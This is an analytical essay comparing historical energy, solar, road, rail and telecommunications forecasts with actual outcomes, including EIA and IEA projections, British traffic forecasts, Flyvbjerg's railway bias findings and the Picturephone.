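The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has published its *Annual Energy Outlook* since the early 1980s. The central projection, the Reference case, assumes that existing laws stay in force and that temporary tax credits end on schedule. In *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, the agency's review of the editions from 1982 to 1998, Holte and Reiser admit that this assumption "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error". The EIA needs the assumption because Congress and government departments use the model to test proposed laws against a fixed baseline. Holte and Reiser also acknowledge that many readers treat the results as forecasts.

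The early record looked excellent for quantities. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 1.7 per cent for both total energy use and electricity sales. Price forecasts were much less accurate, with average errors of 35 to 72 per cent for oil, coal and natural gas.

Some of that accuracy came from luck. The first edition projected American oil use in 1990 at 16.99 million barrels a day, which was exactly right. But its projection for transport was about 2.5 million barrels a day too low, and those for buildings, industry and power stations together were too high by roughly the same amount. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* found the same pattern in the years 1982 to 2003, with small errors in total energy use concealing much larger errors in individual sectors.

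O'Neill and Desai found another pair of errors within the total. They scored the projections made from 1982 onwards and first divided each error into three parts: a wrong starting figure, ordinary variation from year to year, and a wrong trend. Starting figures mattered little. Ordinary variation, which a long-range model cannot remove, contributed about 1 per cent. At longer horizons, most of the error came from the trend.

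They then used the fact that energy use equals GDP multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. For horizons of ten years or more, the EIA's figures for GDP were more than 15 per cent too high, and its figures for energy intensity were more than 15 per cent too low. With both errors at exactly 15 per cent, the result is

1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98,

so projected energy use is only 2 per cent too low. The actual average error for horizons of 10 to 13 years was about 4 per cent. A forecaster who corrected only one of the two figures would have made the total much worse. O'Neill and Desai also found no improvement in the projections since 1982, even though the EIA had introduced a more detailed model in 1994.

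EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) shows how the spread of the agency's errors changes with the forecast horizon. For electricity sales, the standard deviation of the errors is 0.8 per cent in the first projected year, 4.6 per cent five years later, 8.6 per cent after ten years and 12.3 per cent after fifteen. For total energy use, it levels off at about 8 per cent after ten years. Later forecasters can use such figures to build prediction intervals, but a standard deviation measures only how far errors scatter around their own average, so it misses any bias they share. For solar power fourteen years after the first projected year, the standard deviation is only 0.2 per cent because the two editions old enough to score were 97.4 and 97.2 per cent too low.

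### Flat demand after 2007

The second set of forecasts is the EIA's projections of American electricity sales in 2020. Actual sales were 3,765 billion kilowatt-hours in 2007 and 3,718 billion in 2020. The table counts each forecast's horizon from the year in its edition's title.

| Edition | Horizon (years) | Projected sales in 2020 (billion kWh) | Error ratio | Growth-rate error (points a year) |
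|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 22 | 4,308 | 1.16 | +0.7 |
| 2000 | 20 | 4,350 | 1.17 | +0.8 |
| 2002 | 18 | 4,916 | 1.32 | +1.6 |
| 2005 | 15 | 4,811 | 1.29 | +1.7 |
| 2008 | 12 | 4,261 | 1.15 | +1.1 |
| 2011 | 9 | 3,976 | 1.07 | +0.7 |
| 2014 | 6 | 3,986 | 1.07 | +1.2 |
| 2017 | 3 | 3,806 | 1.02 | +0.8 |

The pandemic depressed sales in 2020, but they were only 2 per cent higher in 2021, so the choice of year makes little difference. These errors are much smaller than those of the 1970s forecasts for 2000. Even so, the 1998 edition, forecasting 22 years ahead, came closer to the actual figure than the 2005 edition, forecasting 15 years ahead.

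The projections worsened because the EIA responded to recent news. In the 1990s its electricity projections had generally been too low; the 1994 edition, for example, was 7.6 per cent short for 2010. Then the economy grew by more than 4 per cent a year from 1997 to 2000. In the 2000 edition, the agency assumed that GDP would grow by 2.2 per cent a year to 2020. A year later it raised that assumption to 3.0 per cent, and its projection of electricity sales in 2020 rose by 10 per cent. GDP actually grew by about 1.8 per cent a year.

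Between the two editions, assumed GDP growth rose by 0.8 percentage points and projected growth in electricity sales rose by about 0.45 points. If nothing else important changed in the model, the 2001 edition's GDP assumption, which was 1.2 points too high, would account for roughly half of its error in electricity growth.

The offset that O'Neill and Desai had found also disappeared. Every edition from 2001 to 2008 assumed GDP growth to 2020 that was 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points a year too high. But the EIA was now also overestimating energy intensity, in 96 per cent of the comparisons in its 2022 review, so both errors pushed projected energy use upwards. The average error for electricity sales was 7.4 per cent in that review, compared with 1.7 per cent in the 1998 review, although the later review covers longer horizons.

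The EIA's latest evaluation, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), replaces the earlier tables of errors with charts and a data file. It also explains why the agency projected too much demand. New efficiency standards and building codes reduced demand after the projections were made. The economy grew more slowly after the 2008 financial crisis than the EIA had assumed, and activity moved towards industries that use less energy. The Reference case also assumes that laws will never change, which biases it upwards because new laws usually save energy.

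Utilities made similar mistakes. In 2018 the trade publication Utility Dive reported RMI's estimate that their forecasts had overstated growth by about 1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over a decade. RMI's Mark Dyson estimated that this had left 40 gigawatts of generating capacity beyond the normal safety margin. Ken Seiden of the consultancy Navigant blamed econometric models, which fail when the industry's structure changes. He wanted utilities to forecast efficiency, rooftop solar and electric cars separately and add up the results.

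Rooftop solar complicated demand forecasts because a grid operator's meters record only the electricity a house takes from the grid. If the owner installs panels, demand appears to fall even though the house uses as much as before. PJM, which runs the grid in several mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, changed its method to account for this. It added estimated past solar output back to the metered figures, forecast total use from the corrected history, and then subtracted a separate forecast of solar output. It also included an explicit measure of energy efficiency in its model. PJM said the changes had made its forecasts more accurate.

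### Growth returns in the 2020s

By 2018 several grid operators had adjusted their forecasts to reflect flat demand. Utility Dive reported that New England's operator expected electricity use to fall by 0.6 per cent a year over ten years, and New York's expected a fall of 0.14 per cent a year. PJM expected peak demand to rise by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent.

National demand began to grow again soon afterwards, rising by an average of 2.1 per cent a year over five years after 15 nearly flat ones, according to an extract from the EIA's 2026 outlook in REGlobal. BIC Magazine reported that the EIA expected growth of 4 per cent a year in PJM's region and 11 per cent a year on the main Texas grid in 2025 and 2026, much of it from data centres and factories. These figures are for electricity sales rather than peak demand, so they are not an exact test of PJM's 2018 forecast, but the contrast is large.

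In a 2018 analysis, NREL estimated that a broad switch to electric vehicles and other electrical equipment could steadily increase electricity use by 80 billion kilowatt-hours a year for three decades, according to Utility Dive. That was about 2.1 per cent of sales at the time, the same rate as the growth that followed. But NREL expected most of the increase to come from electric vehicles, so the match is little evidence that it understood the causes.

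Despite the new growth, electricity sales remain below the EIA's old projections. If sales grew by 2.1 per cent a year from 2020, they reached about 4,100 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. In its 2002 edition, the agency expected sales to reach that level in 2009. Even in its projections from 1998 to 2000, the oldest that extended to 2020, the agency expected sales in that year to be about 5 per cent above this estimate for 2025.

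### Solar power

Official forecasters erred in the opposite direction on solar power, and by far more. In 2007 the EIA projected that the United States would generate 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours of solar electricity in 2021. The country generated 163.7 billion, 47 times as much. The agency raised its projection for 2021 to 18.7 billion in 2010, 37.6 billion in 2013 and 115.1 billion in 2016. Its 2020 projection, 181.1 billion, was slightly too high.

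The assumption about existing laws was partly responsible. Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar projects, but in the model they expired. In the 2010 edition, projected solar output rises quickly until 2016 and then barely changes, as one would expect if builders lost their subsidy. Solar panel costs also fell faster than the EIA had assumed. From 2015 the agency substantially revised the model's inputs, and the projections improved.

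The IEA, which covers the whole world, took longer. In 2000 it forecast that the world would have a total of 18 gigawatts of solar panels by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. Well before 2020, the world was installing about that much every year. In the central scenario of the IEA's 2018 *World Energy Outlook*, annual installations decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By late 2025 the agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts to be installed that year, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported.

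The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra drew these projections on one graph. Each starts at the latest actual figure and stays almost flat, while actual installations climb steeply past it. Koomey observes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised the starting point every year but never seemed to change the trend. The utilities did much the same in the late 1980s.

The IEA's usual defence is that its scenarios depend on stated policies and are not forecasts. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) unkindly paraphrases this as saying that any error comes from reading the scenario as a forecast. The defence is partly valid, since governments did keep adding subsidies and targets, but it does not explain why the agency left the slope of its solar projections nearly flat after including each new round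 of policies in its assumptions. The article also quotes the IEA's description of its model as one that replicates how energy markets work, and such a model should account for falling costs as well as policy.

The IEA also publishes shorter-term renewable energy reports, which it calls forecasts, and these had the same bias. In 2020 it forecast that the world would add 1,092 gigawatts of renewable capacity between 2022 and 2026. Two years later its figure was 76 per cent higher, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that in 2021 the IEA forecast nearly 40 per cent more additions for that year than it had twelve months earlier, when it expected the pandemic to do more damage. New policies may explain some of the 76 per cent increase, but a forecast is supposed to allow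 for likely policy changes.

According to pv magazine, a study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while its projections for solar power were far too low. Solar supplied so little of the world's energy for most of that period that even a large error hardly changed the total.

The agency's recent projections are much higher, but they still level off. In 2025 the IEA expected annual solar installations to fall from nearly 600 gigawatts that year to a little over 500 in 2026, and to be about 540 in 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency cited slowdowns in China and the United States. It may be right this time, since growth in any market must eventually slow, but it has projected a plateau many times before.

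## Road, rail and air traffic forecasts compared with counts

In 1989 the Department of Transport forecast how much traffic British roads would carry in 2025, and the official count for 2025 came out in May 2026. The forecast covered 36 years, about as many as the 1963 American energy study, so it is one of the longest tests available for any kind of infrastructure.

### The British forecast for 2025

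A minister told Parliament that the department expected vehicle miles to rise by 83 to 142 per cent from 1988 to 2025 (Hansard, 1990). He called the figures "demand forecasts, not targets" and said the high and low ends were equally possible.

Official figures in Hansard (1993) put traffic in Great Britain in 1988 at 375.7 billion vehicle kilometres, or 233.4 billion miles. The count for 2025 in the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain* is 342.6 billion miles. The rise is therefore

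342.6 ÷ 233.4 = 1.47, or 47 per cent.

The low forecast implied 427 billion miles (1.83 × 233.4 billion), and the high forecast implied 565 billion. The table compares both with two naive baselines, counting 37 years from the 1988 base.

| Forecast or rule | Rise, 1988 to 2025 | Traffic in 2025 (billion miles) | Error ratio | Growth-rate error (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low forecast | 83% | 427 | 1.25 | +0.6 |
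| High forecast | 142% | 565 | 1.65 | +1.4 |
| No growth after 1988 | 0% | 233 | 0.68 | −1.0 |
| Growth rate of 1978 to 1988 continues | 311% | 958 | 2.80 | +2.8 |

Traffic grew by 46 per cent in the ten years before 1988, then took 37 years to grow by about the same percentage again. The department foresaw much of this slowdown, since its forecast was far more accurate than one that continued the recent growth rate. But the middle of its range, a rise of about 112 per cent, was no more accurate than a forecast of no growth.

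The pandemic explains only part of the error. Traffic in 2025 was 1.2 per cent above its 2019 level, so it had recovered but lost about six years of growth. If the low forecast rose at a steady rate, it was already about 14 per cent too high in 2019.

Changes in the counts also affect the comparison. An answer in Hansard (1985) gives traffic in 1980 as 252.9 billion kilometres, while the 1993 answer gives 271.9 billion for the same year, 7.5 per cent more. An error of that size in the 1988 figure would still leave the low forecast about 16 per cent too high, but it could easily distort the measured accuracy of a five-year forecast.

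Traffic in the first few years gave little indication of later traffic. An answer in Hansard (1993) compares the forecast with traffic up to 1992, using an index with 1988 as 100. In 1989 the index was 108, above the high forecast of 105. In 1992, after a recession, it was again 108, below the low forecast of 110. The department replied that it did not expect long-term forecasts to be accurate over short periods. Late in 1993 ministers still called the forecast the government's "best view" of future traffic (Hansard, 1993).

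### Exact for 1992, a fifth too high for 1980

The department had used or made five other national forecasts since about 1970. A minister listed all six in Hansard (1993) as index numbers, with traffic in 1968 set at 100. From the 1975-based forecast onwards, each has a low and a high figure.

| Base year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (actual 144) | Forecast for 1992 (actual 218) | Error ratio in 1992 | Growth-rate error to 1992 (points a year) |
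|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 173 | 218 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 1971 | 160 | 203 | 0.93 | −0.3 |
| 1975 | 145–160 | 190–215 | 0.87–0.99 | −0.8 to −0.1 |
| 1978 | – | 160–189 | 0.73–0.87 | −2.2 to −1.0 |
| 1982 | – | 174–197 | 0.80–0.90 | −2.3 to −1.0 |
| 1988 | – | 222–236 | 1.02–1.08 | +0.5 to +2.0 |

The oldest forecast was exactly right for 1992, 24 years after its base year, but 20 per cent too high for 1980. It predicted that traffic would grow by 73 per cent from 1968 to 1980 and by 26 per cent from 1980 to 1992. Traffic actually grew by 44 per cent and then by 51 per cent, so the two errors cancelled out, as they did in the 1963 energy study.

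In 1980 the department seemed to be learning, because each revision had brought its forecast closer to actual traffic. By 1992 it was clear that the revisions of the 1970s had made the forecasts worse. Matching the count in one year is therefore not enough to make a long-range forecast correct. Road planners also need to know about the years in between, and the 1968-based forecast was poor for those years, with errors of 14 to 20 per cent from 1975 to 1985.

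The forecasts based on 1978 and 1982 were too low because traffic had stagnated after the oil shocks and the department expected slow growth to last. Danish forecasters made the same assumption. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl 2013, first published in 2005) reports that the error in Danish road forecasts rose from 3 to 55 per cent between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. The forecasters had fitted their models to years of high petrol prices and falling wages, and when those effects faded, traffic boomed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this assumption drag, a fault O'Neill and Desai also saw in oil price forecasts.

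Figures in Hansard (1989) show that British traffic grew faster than the department's high forecast in four of the five years from 1984 to 1988. Annual growth reached 6.1 per cent, against an expected maximum of about 3 per cent. The department responded to the boom within months by issuing the much higher forecast for 2025.

The forecast it replaced was too low for 2000 but did better over a longer period. A minister used it in Hansard (1988) to predict that traffic would grow by 12 to 28 per cent from 1987 to 2000. The Department for Transport's *Roads and traffic summary* gives figures for 2010 that imply actual growth of about 33 per cent, so the forecast was 4 to 16 per cent too low. In April 1989, shortly before the revision, the same minister gave figures in Hansard (1989) that implied car traffic would grow by 20 to 46 per cent from 1988 to 2015. All motor traffic, about four-fifths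 of which is cars, grew by 33 per cent from 1988 to 2014, according to the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2014*. The department had therefore replaced a range that probably contained the outcome for 2015 with one that proved too high for 2025. The American energy agency made much the same mistake when it raised its growth assumptions after the boom of the late 1990s.

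### Car ownership, income and saturation

British traffic forecasting grew out of work by J. C. Tanner at the government's road research laboratory. In 1962, Tanner published a method for predicting the number of vehicles. The basic calculation multiplies population, cars per person, and miles driven per car. Cars per person was the hardest to predict because car ownership was rising fast.

Tanner's answer was saturation. The percentage growth in car ownership falls as ownership rises, because fewer people are left who want a car and have none. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is proportional to the remaining gap:

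growth rate = k × (S − y),

where y is the number of cars per person, S is the saturation level and k is a constant estimated from past data. Suppose there is one car for every ten people, ownership is growing by 8 per cent a year, and saturation is at 0.5 cars per person. Then k is 0.2. Growth slows to 4 per cent when ownership reaches 0.3, and to 2 per cent when it reaches 0.4.

The saturation level, S, is hard to choose long before the curve has visibly bent, because early data are almost the same for different values of S. If saturation in this example is really at 0.6 cars per person, with the same starting point and initial growth, ownership after five years differs from the forecast by less than half a per cent. After 25 years it is 10 per cent higher, and eventually 20 per cent higher.

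Tanner (1978), in *Long-Term Forecasting of Vehicle Ownership and Road Traffic*, compared earlier forecasts for 1975 with the outcome and modified the model. Growth in British car ownership had slowed abruptly, but other evidence suggested that saturation was still some way off, and a plain logistic curve could not easily fit both. Econometricians had long objected that the method extended a curve instead of explaining it. Income and the cost of motoring came to play a larger part in the forecasts. By 1988, the department based its national forecasts on how traffic had varied with GDP, fuel prices and changes in behaviour over time (Hansard, 1988). It produced the high and low figures by varying GDP growth and fuel prices, so the range made no allowance for a change in the relationship between income and driving.

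That relationship did change. Havaei-Ahary's official statistical release, *Road Traffic Estimates* (2019), gives traffic growth of 50 per cent in the 1980s, 14 per cent in the 1990s and 6 per cent in the 2000s. Recession in the early 1990s and a fuel price spike followed by a downturn after 2007 explain some of the slowdown. Traffic peaked in 2007 and then fell for three years in a row, for the first time since records began in 1949. But growth was already weakening before the financial crisis. TransportXtra's *DfT joins the debate about the drivers of road traffic demand* reports that annual traffic rose by 34 billion miles in the decade to 2007, compared with 62 billion in the decade before.

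The slowdown came from a fall in the average distance each car covered, from about 9,400 miles a year to 8,200, and not from the number of cars, as the saturation model would have suggested. The number of cars grew faster than car traffic between 2002 and 2013, mostly because there were 10 per cent more households, each with about as many cars as before.

In April 1989 the minister expected 23.4 to 26.1 million cars in 2015, each driven about as far as in 1988. Havaei-Ahary's figures imply that Britain already had about 29 million by 2013. The department underestimated the number of cars and overestimated the mileage of each, so its forecast of car traffic looked more accurate than either of the estimates behind it.

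Van traffic nearly doubled between 1993 and 2018, while car traffic rose by 21 per cent. Havaei-Ahary suggests that possible reasons include online shopping and home delivery, changes to company car taxes, and lighter regulation than for lorries. Forecasters in 1989 would have struggled to predict online shopping.

The Department for Transport later changed how it chose a base year. *Road Transport Forecasts 2008* explains that the department chose 2003 partly because the economy was then in the middle of its cycle, since starting from a year of unusually high or low traffic can bias a forecast. The year 1988 was unusual, with traffic growing by more than 7 per cent. But traffic never fell back to its 1988 level, so the starting level explains little of the error for 2025. The boom probably added more to the error by making fast growth seem normal.

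The Department for Transport now publishes several scenarios instead of a single high and low forecast. In one update, projected traffic rose in all of them by different amounts. Stonham (2025), in *Goodwin to share traffic forecast concerns at Modelling World discussion with DfT*, reports that the transport researcher Phil Goodwin still finds that actual traffic is regularly well below the department's forecasts.

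### American forecasts of vehicle miles

In the United States, state and local agencies estimate future traffic on individual stretches of road, and the Department of Transportation adds up their figures to produce the federal forecast in its regular report to Congress on the condition of the roads. The department uses the 20-year totals to estimate how much the country should spend on roads.

Sundquist's *New travel demand projections are due from U.S. DOT* checks six of these reports, starting with the one from 1999. All 61 yearly figures that could then be compared with actual traffic were too high. The 1999 report was more than 22 per cent too high for 2012, an error of about 1.3 percentage points a year from 1997, when its projection starts. The 2012 report was nearly 11 per cent too high for 2012 itself, because its projection started from 2008 data.

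The 61 comparisons come from overlapping reports that were all affected by the same slump in driving, and none had yet reached its 20-year target date. They still show that the agencies hardly changed the slope of their projections from one report to the next, even as national traffic growth weakened in the 1990s and turned negative in the following decade.

Decades of growth supported the states' forecasts. From 1945 to 2005, vehicle miles grew nearly twelvefold, or more than 4 per cent a year, according to the US National Academies. Planners in the 1990s and early 2000s assumed this growth would continue and predicted gridlock and a need for many new roads. But growth had been slowing for some time. *Impacts of Investment*, a chapter of the 2002 report to Congress, puts it at 2.99 per cent a year for 1980 to 2000 and notes a long-term trend towards lower rates.

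That chapter also partly defends the forecasts. The federal model treats the states' figures as projections that hold only if governments improve the roads enough to keep the cost of driving constant, including time spent in traffic. If congestion worsens, some people change routes, take a train or stay at home. Building more road therefore creates some of the traffic used to justify it. The British minister quoted earlier denied this in 1990, telling Parliament that road improvements would not measurably affect total demand. But congestion does not seem enough to explain an error of 22 per cent in a period when total driving fell after a recession.

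According to McCahill in *U.S. DOT*, the Department of Transportation acknowledged in its 2015 report that states tend to predict too little traffic when driving is growing fast and too much when growth is slowing or negative. It added that many states waited to see whether new data marked a lasting trend or a passing event. The wait was long because driving per person began to fall in 2005 and stayed low for nearly a decade.

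Waiting to see whether a change in trend lasts can be reasonable. The British forecasters of the late 1970s assumed too soon that the effect of the oil shocks was permanent, and then missed the boom. Always trusting new data will mislead forecasters when a break in trend is temporary, but they will miss lasting breaks if they never trust it.

A county may reasonably expect new houses and traffic, but if most counties expect to grow faster than average, their forecasts will add up to more than any plausible growth in the national population. McCahill notes that local forecasters often did not allow for such national changes.

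Federal officials moved away from the states' figures in stages. Their 2013 report kept the states' growth rate of 1.85 per cent a year but added an alternative of 1.36 per cent (Sundquist 2014, *U.S. DOT highway travel demand estimates continue to overshoot reality*). Soon afterwards the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) published a still lower forecast (McCahill 2015, *FHWA twice revised VMT forecasts downward in 2014*). The 2015 report lowered the states' new figure of 1.41 per cent to 1.04 per cent, the lowest forecast in fifty years.

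The current forecast is lower again. FHWA (2025) expects vehicle miles to grow by 0.7 per cent a year from 2023 to 2043 and by 0.6 per cent over thirty years, partly because it assumes population growth of only 0.2 per cent a year. The 20-year rate ranges from 0.5 per cent under pessimistic economic assumptions to 1.0 per cent under optimistic ones. The agency says remote work and self-driving cars are also sources of uncertainty. A range of half a percentage point looks too narrow, since the 1999 forecast was off by about 1.3 percentage points a year.

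### Roads, railways and airports one at a time

Nearly all large studies of individual transport projects compare forecast traffic with actual traffic in the year the project opens. They therefore test forecasts over the few years between the decision to build and the opening, but not the 20-year forecasts that engineers use to decide how large a road should be.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 210 projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. For each one, they compared the traffic forecast available when officials decided to build with the actual traffic in the first year of operation.

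For railways, the forecasts were on average 106 per cent too high, an error ratio of about 2. Only 27 of the 210 projects were railways, and the figure excludes two German lines that the researchers treated as statistical outliers. Including them lowers the average overestimate to 65 per cent. The researchers seem to have derived both percentages from the average shortfall in passengers. Without the outliers, ridership was on average 51 per cent below forecast, so the typical forecast was about twice the outcome. The confidence interval for the 106 per cent figure runs from 66 to 170 per cent, so it is far more certain that the forecasts were too high than by how much.

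The planners of Bangkok's Skytrain forecast 2.5 times as many passengers as it actually carried. As a result, the operator had platforms too long for its shortened trains, idle carriages in the depot and financial trouble.

Road forecasts had much less bias. Actual traffic on the 183 roads, bridges and tunnels was 9.5 per cent higher than forecast on average, and forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low. But half missed by more than 20 per cent, and a quarter by more than 40. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that neither road nor rail forecasts improved over the thirty years.

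A research programme of the National Academies later assembled a much larger sample, with forecasts and counts for 1,291 road projects in six American states and four European countries. Traffic was on average 5.6 per cent lower than forecast, whereas the earlier study had found it higher. The average error, ignoring direction, was 17 per cent. In nine cases out of ten, the count was between 38 per cent below the forecast and 37 per cent above it.

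The sample is not random. One agency supplied 44 per cent of it. About nine in ten of the projects opened in 2003 or later, and many of these were routine resurfacings. The researchers also had to estimate opening dates for over a third of the projects.

Much of the average error came from the recession that began in 2008. The National Academies estimate that each additional percentage point of unemployment cuts traffic on a road by about 3 per cent. If unemployment is 9.5 per cent instead of 4.5 when a road opens, traffic will be about 15 per cent lower. After adjusting for this, members of the research team found that traffic was 1.3 per cent above forecast on average. The adjustment also widened the spread of errors, so the recession does not explain the inaccuracy of individual forecasts.

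Consistent with the national record, the same researchers found that roads opened before 2003, while Americans were driving more each year, generally carried more traffic than forecast, while roads opened later, when driving per person had stopped growing, carried less. The National Academies conclude that forecasters implicitly assume current economic conditions will persist.

Errors were larger when five or more years separated the forecast from the count. Travel models, which use population, land use and the road network, did better than simple extensions of past traffic counts. Forecasters who combined the two by judgement did slightly worse than those who used models alone. Accuracy improved over time, contrary to what Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, though perhaps only because the later projects were more routine.

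Many of the errors would not have changed what engineers built. Roads are built in whole lanes, so a forecast can be 15 per cent wrong and still lead to the right width. Of 3,912 road segments in the sample, 36 would have needed another lane to give the planned level of service, and 158 could have been built with fewer. A forecast that is double the actual demand is more likely to lead to a railway or power station of the wrong size.

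There is much less evidence on air traffic forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Maldonado of 22 American airports, which found that forecast errors did not depend on airport size. That result does not give the size or direction of the errors, so it cannot show whether airport planners were as optimistic as railway planners. It also does not test a 20-year forecast.

### Why railway forecasts run high

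Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that many railway forecasts were deliberately too high. They say promoters exaggerate passenger numbers and understate costs to win government approval, which they call strategic misrepresentation. They reason that honest mistakes would be too high about as often as too low, as is roughly true of road forecasts, but more than nine in ten railway forecasts were too high. Railway promoters also compete harder for special grants, so they have more to gain from an impressive forecast. When the researchers collected explanations for the errors, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common for railways but was not a main cause for roads.

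The explanations are weak evidence, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues partly concede. Some came from project managers and others from outside researchers, and the data do not always show which. People's accounts of why a forecast failed may also be inaccurate.

Eliasson and Fosgerau proposed a different explanation in 2013, which does not require dishonesty. Governments tend to build the projects with the highest forecasts. Suppose three proposed railways would each carry 100,000 passengers a day, and unbiased forecasters predict 70,000, 100,000 and 130,000. If the government funds only the third, it will carry 30,000 fewer passengers a day than forecast. Anyone who checks only completed projects will then find that forecasts were too high, even though the forecasters were unbiased.

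Selection could in principle produce an error as large as the one Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. Suppose honest forecasts typically missed by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, and a government built the proposal with the highest forecast out of every ten with the same true demand. The forecasts for the projects it built would be about double the actual traffic. The effect is weaker in practice because real proposals differ in true demand, and some forecasts are high for that reason. Selection seems unlikely to explain the whole error, but no one can measure its share directly because the rejected lines were never built.

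The contrast with roads does not settle the matter either, because balanced road forecasts do not prove that the forecasters were honest. Many American road projects receive money by formula, so a high forecast matters less for funding. This weakens both the incentive to exaggerate and the tendency to select projects with high forecasts. A low forecast can even help a road's promoters. If they ignore the traffic that a wider road attracts, they will predict too little congestion and so overstate the road's benefits.

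Toll-road traffic in one global sample was 23 per cent below forecast on average, which also fits both explanations. An investor may inflate a forecast to win a contract, but the bidder who honestly overestimates traffic the most is also likely to win.

American railway forecasts appear to have improved somewhat after federal officials began to examine them more closely. In a preliminary study of 19 newer lines, 68 per cent carried less than four-fifths of the passengers forecast, compared with 84 per cent in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample. The samples are too small to establish a real change. Closer review would also reduce dishonest exaggeration and the honest errors on which selection depends.

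Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend comparing each new forecast with the record of similar projects, a method called reference class forecasting. If past railways carried about half the passengers their promoters forecast, a planner with a forecast of 100,000 for a new line would plan for about 50,000. This corrects the average error whether it comes from selection or from exaggeration. It works less well if promoters know about the correction in advance, because they can double their forecasts to cancel it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore also want independent reviews and published forecasts.

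## Case histories of telephone, mobile and internet forecasts

Reference class forecasting needs a record of similar projects, and a company launching a new kind of service may have none. Much of the evidence on telecommunications forecasts therefore comes from histories of individual services.

These case histories can show who spent money because of a forecast, but they overrepresent famous mistakes. Forecasters may do better in this field than those mistakes suggest. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* rates about 80 per cent of the computing and communications forecasts in the 1967 book *The Year 2000* as correct.

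### Early predictions about the telephone

For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected predictions made about the telephone in its early decades and compared them with what happened.

Elon University lists many of the predictions he recorded. People expected the telephone to help doctors and the police, take business from the post office, let people move out of cities, aid criminals, weaken the art of writing and bring world peace. Most of these predictions, except world peace, came at least partly true. Few include a number or a date, so scoring them takes judgement. Some effects were also mixed. For example, the telephone spared people unexpected visits from neighbours, but early callers often shared a line on which others could listen.

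Pool thought the best forecasters both understood the technology and asked who would pay for it. He found several in the telephone business, including Alexander Graham Bell and the engineer John J. Carty. They had an advantage over other forecasters because they could build what they predicted. In 1891 Carty foresaw wireless telephones and a worldwide telephone system. He was less accurate about the social effects, expecting the worldwide system to require a common language and unite humanity in brotherhood.

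Forecasters who asked who would pay were sometimes wrong. In 1878 William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, argued that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He identified the telephone's main competitor, but his argument held only while messengers were cheap and telephones primitive. Bell's American system grew from nearly 600,000 telephones in 1900 to 5.8 million in 1910.

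In 1876 Western Union, the American telegraph company, turned down a chance to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, Western Union's telegraph traffic had more than quadrupled in ten years, so its president had little reason to look for a replacement. Others thought the telephone had promise but expected people to use it for broadcasting. From 1893 a company in Hungary sent news, concerts and lectures over telephone lines, and it eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers, but radio later ended this use of the telephone.

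Pool warned against feeling superior to these forecasters. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," he wrote, meaning that even after the event it is hard to say why a technology succeeded or failed. Experts still disagree, for example, about why the Picturephone failed.

### The Picturephone

In 1963 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, predicted that American households would use 10 million picture phones in 1980, according to *Research Demands on Demand Research* (2014). In 1969 the company was preparing to sell one, the Picturephone, which had a small black-and-white screen. Julius Molnar, executive vice president of AT&T's research laboratories, introduced it in Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*. He predicted that before 2000, about 31 years later, it would displace existing means of communication and make many journeys unnecessary.

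Molnar argued mainly from the history of the telephone, which over the previous fifty years had overtaken letters and telegrams as the main way to communicate over distances. He also cited staff who used the Picturephone between Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters and agreed that seeing a face added a good deal to a call. A trial with 41 sets in the offices of the manufacturer Westinghouse had won enthusiastic users too. But by choosing the telephone as his precedent, Molnar assumed that the Picturephone would also succeed. The Bell staff were also unusual customers, because their colleagues had sets and their employer wanted to sell more Picturephones.

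Commercial Picturephone service began in Pittsburgh in 1970. According to *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* in Invention & Technology, AT&T officials predicted 100,000 subscribers nationwide by 1975, a million by 1980 and 3 million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives the 1975 prediction as 50,000 sets. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets.

PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service* reports that the service peaked at about 500 subscribers. The forecast of 100,000 was 200 times even that peak, a growth-rate error of about 106 percentage points a year over five years. AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationwide in 1973. By 1980 hardly anyone had a picture phone, so an error ratio for the forecast of a million would mean little.

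The Picturephone cost AT&T about $500 million to develop. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll combined the company's market research with his own experience of visual communication. He concluded that it failed mainly because most people did not want to be seen on the telephone, and that technology and cost had little to do with it. In extracts in NYU's *The PicturePhone*, he also blamed the way large companies handle market research, arguing that they report only the positive findings once senior managers have committed to a product. By his account, AT&T's research had found that businesses mostly wanted to send graphics, which fax machines later allowed them to do.

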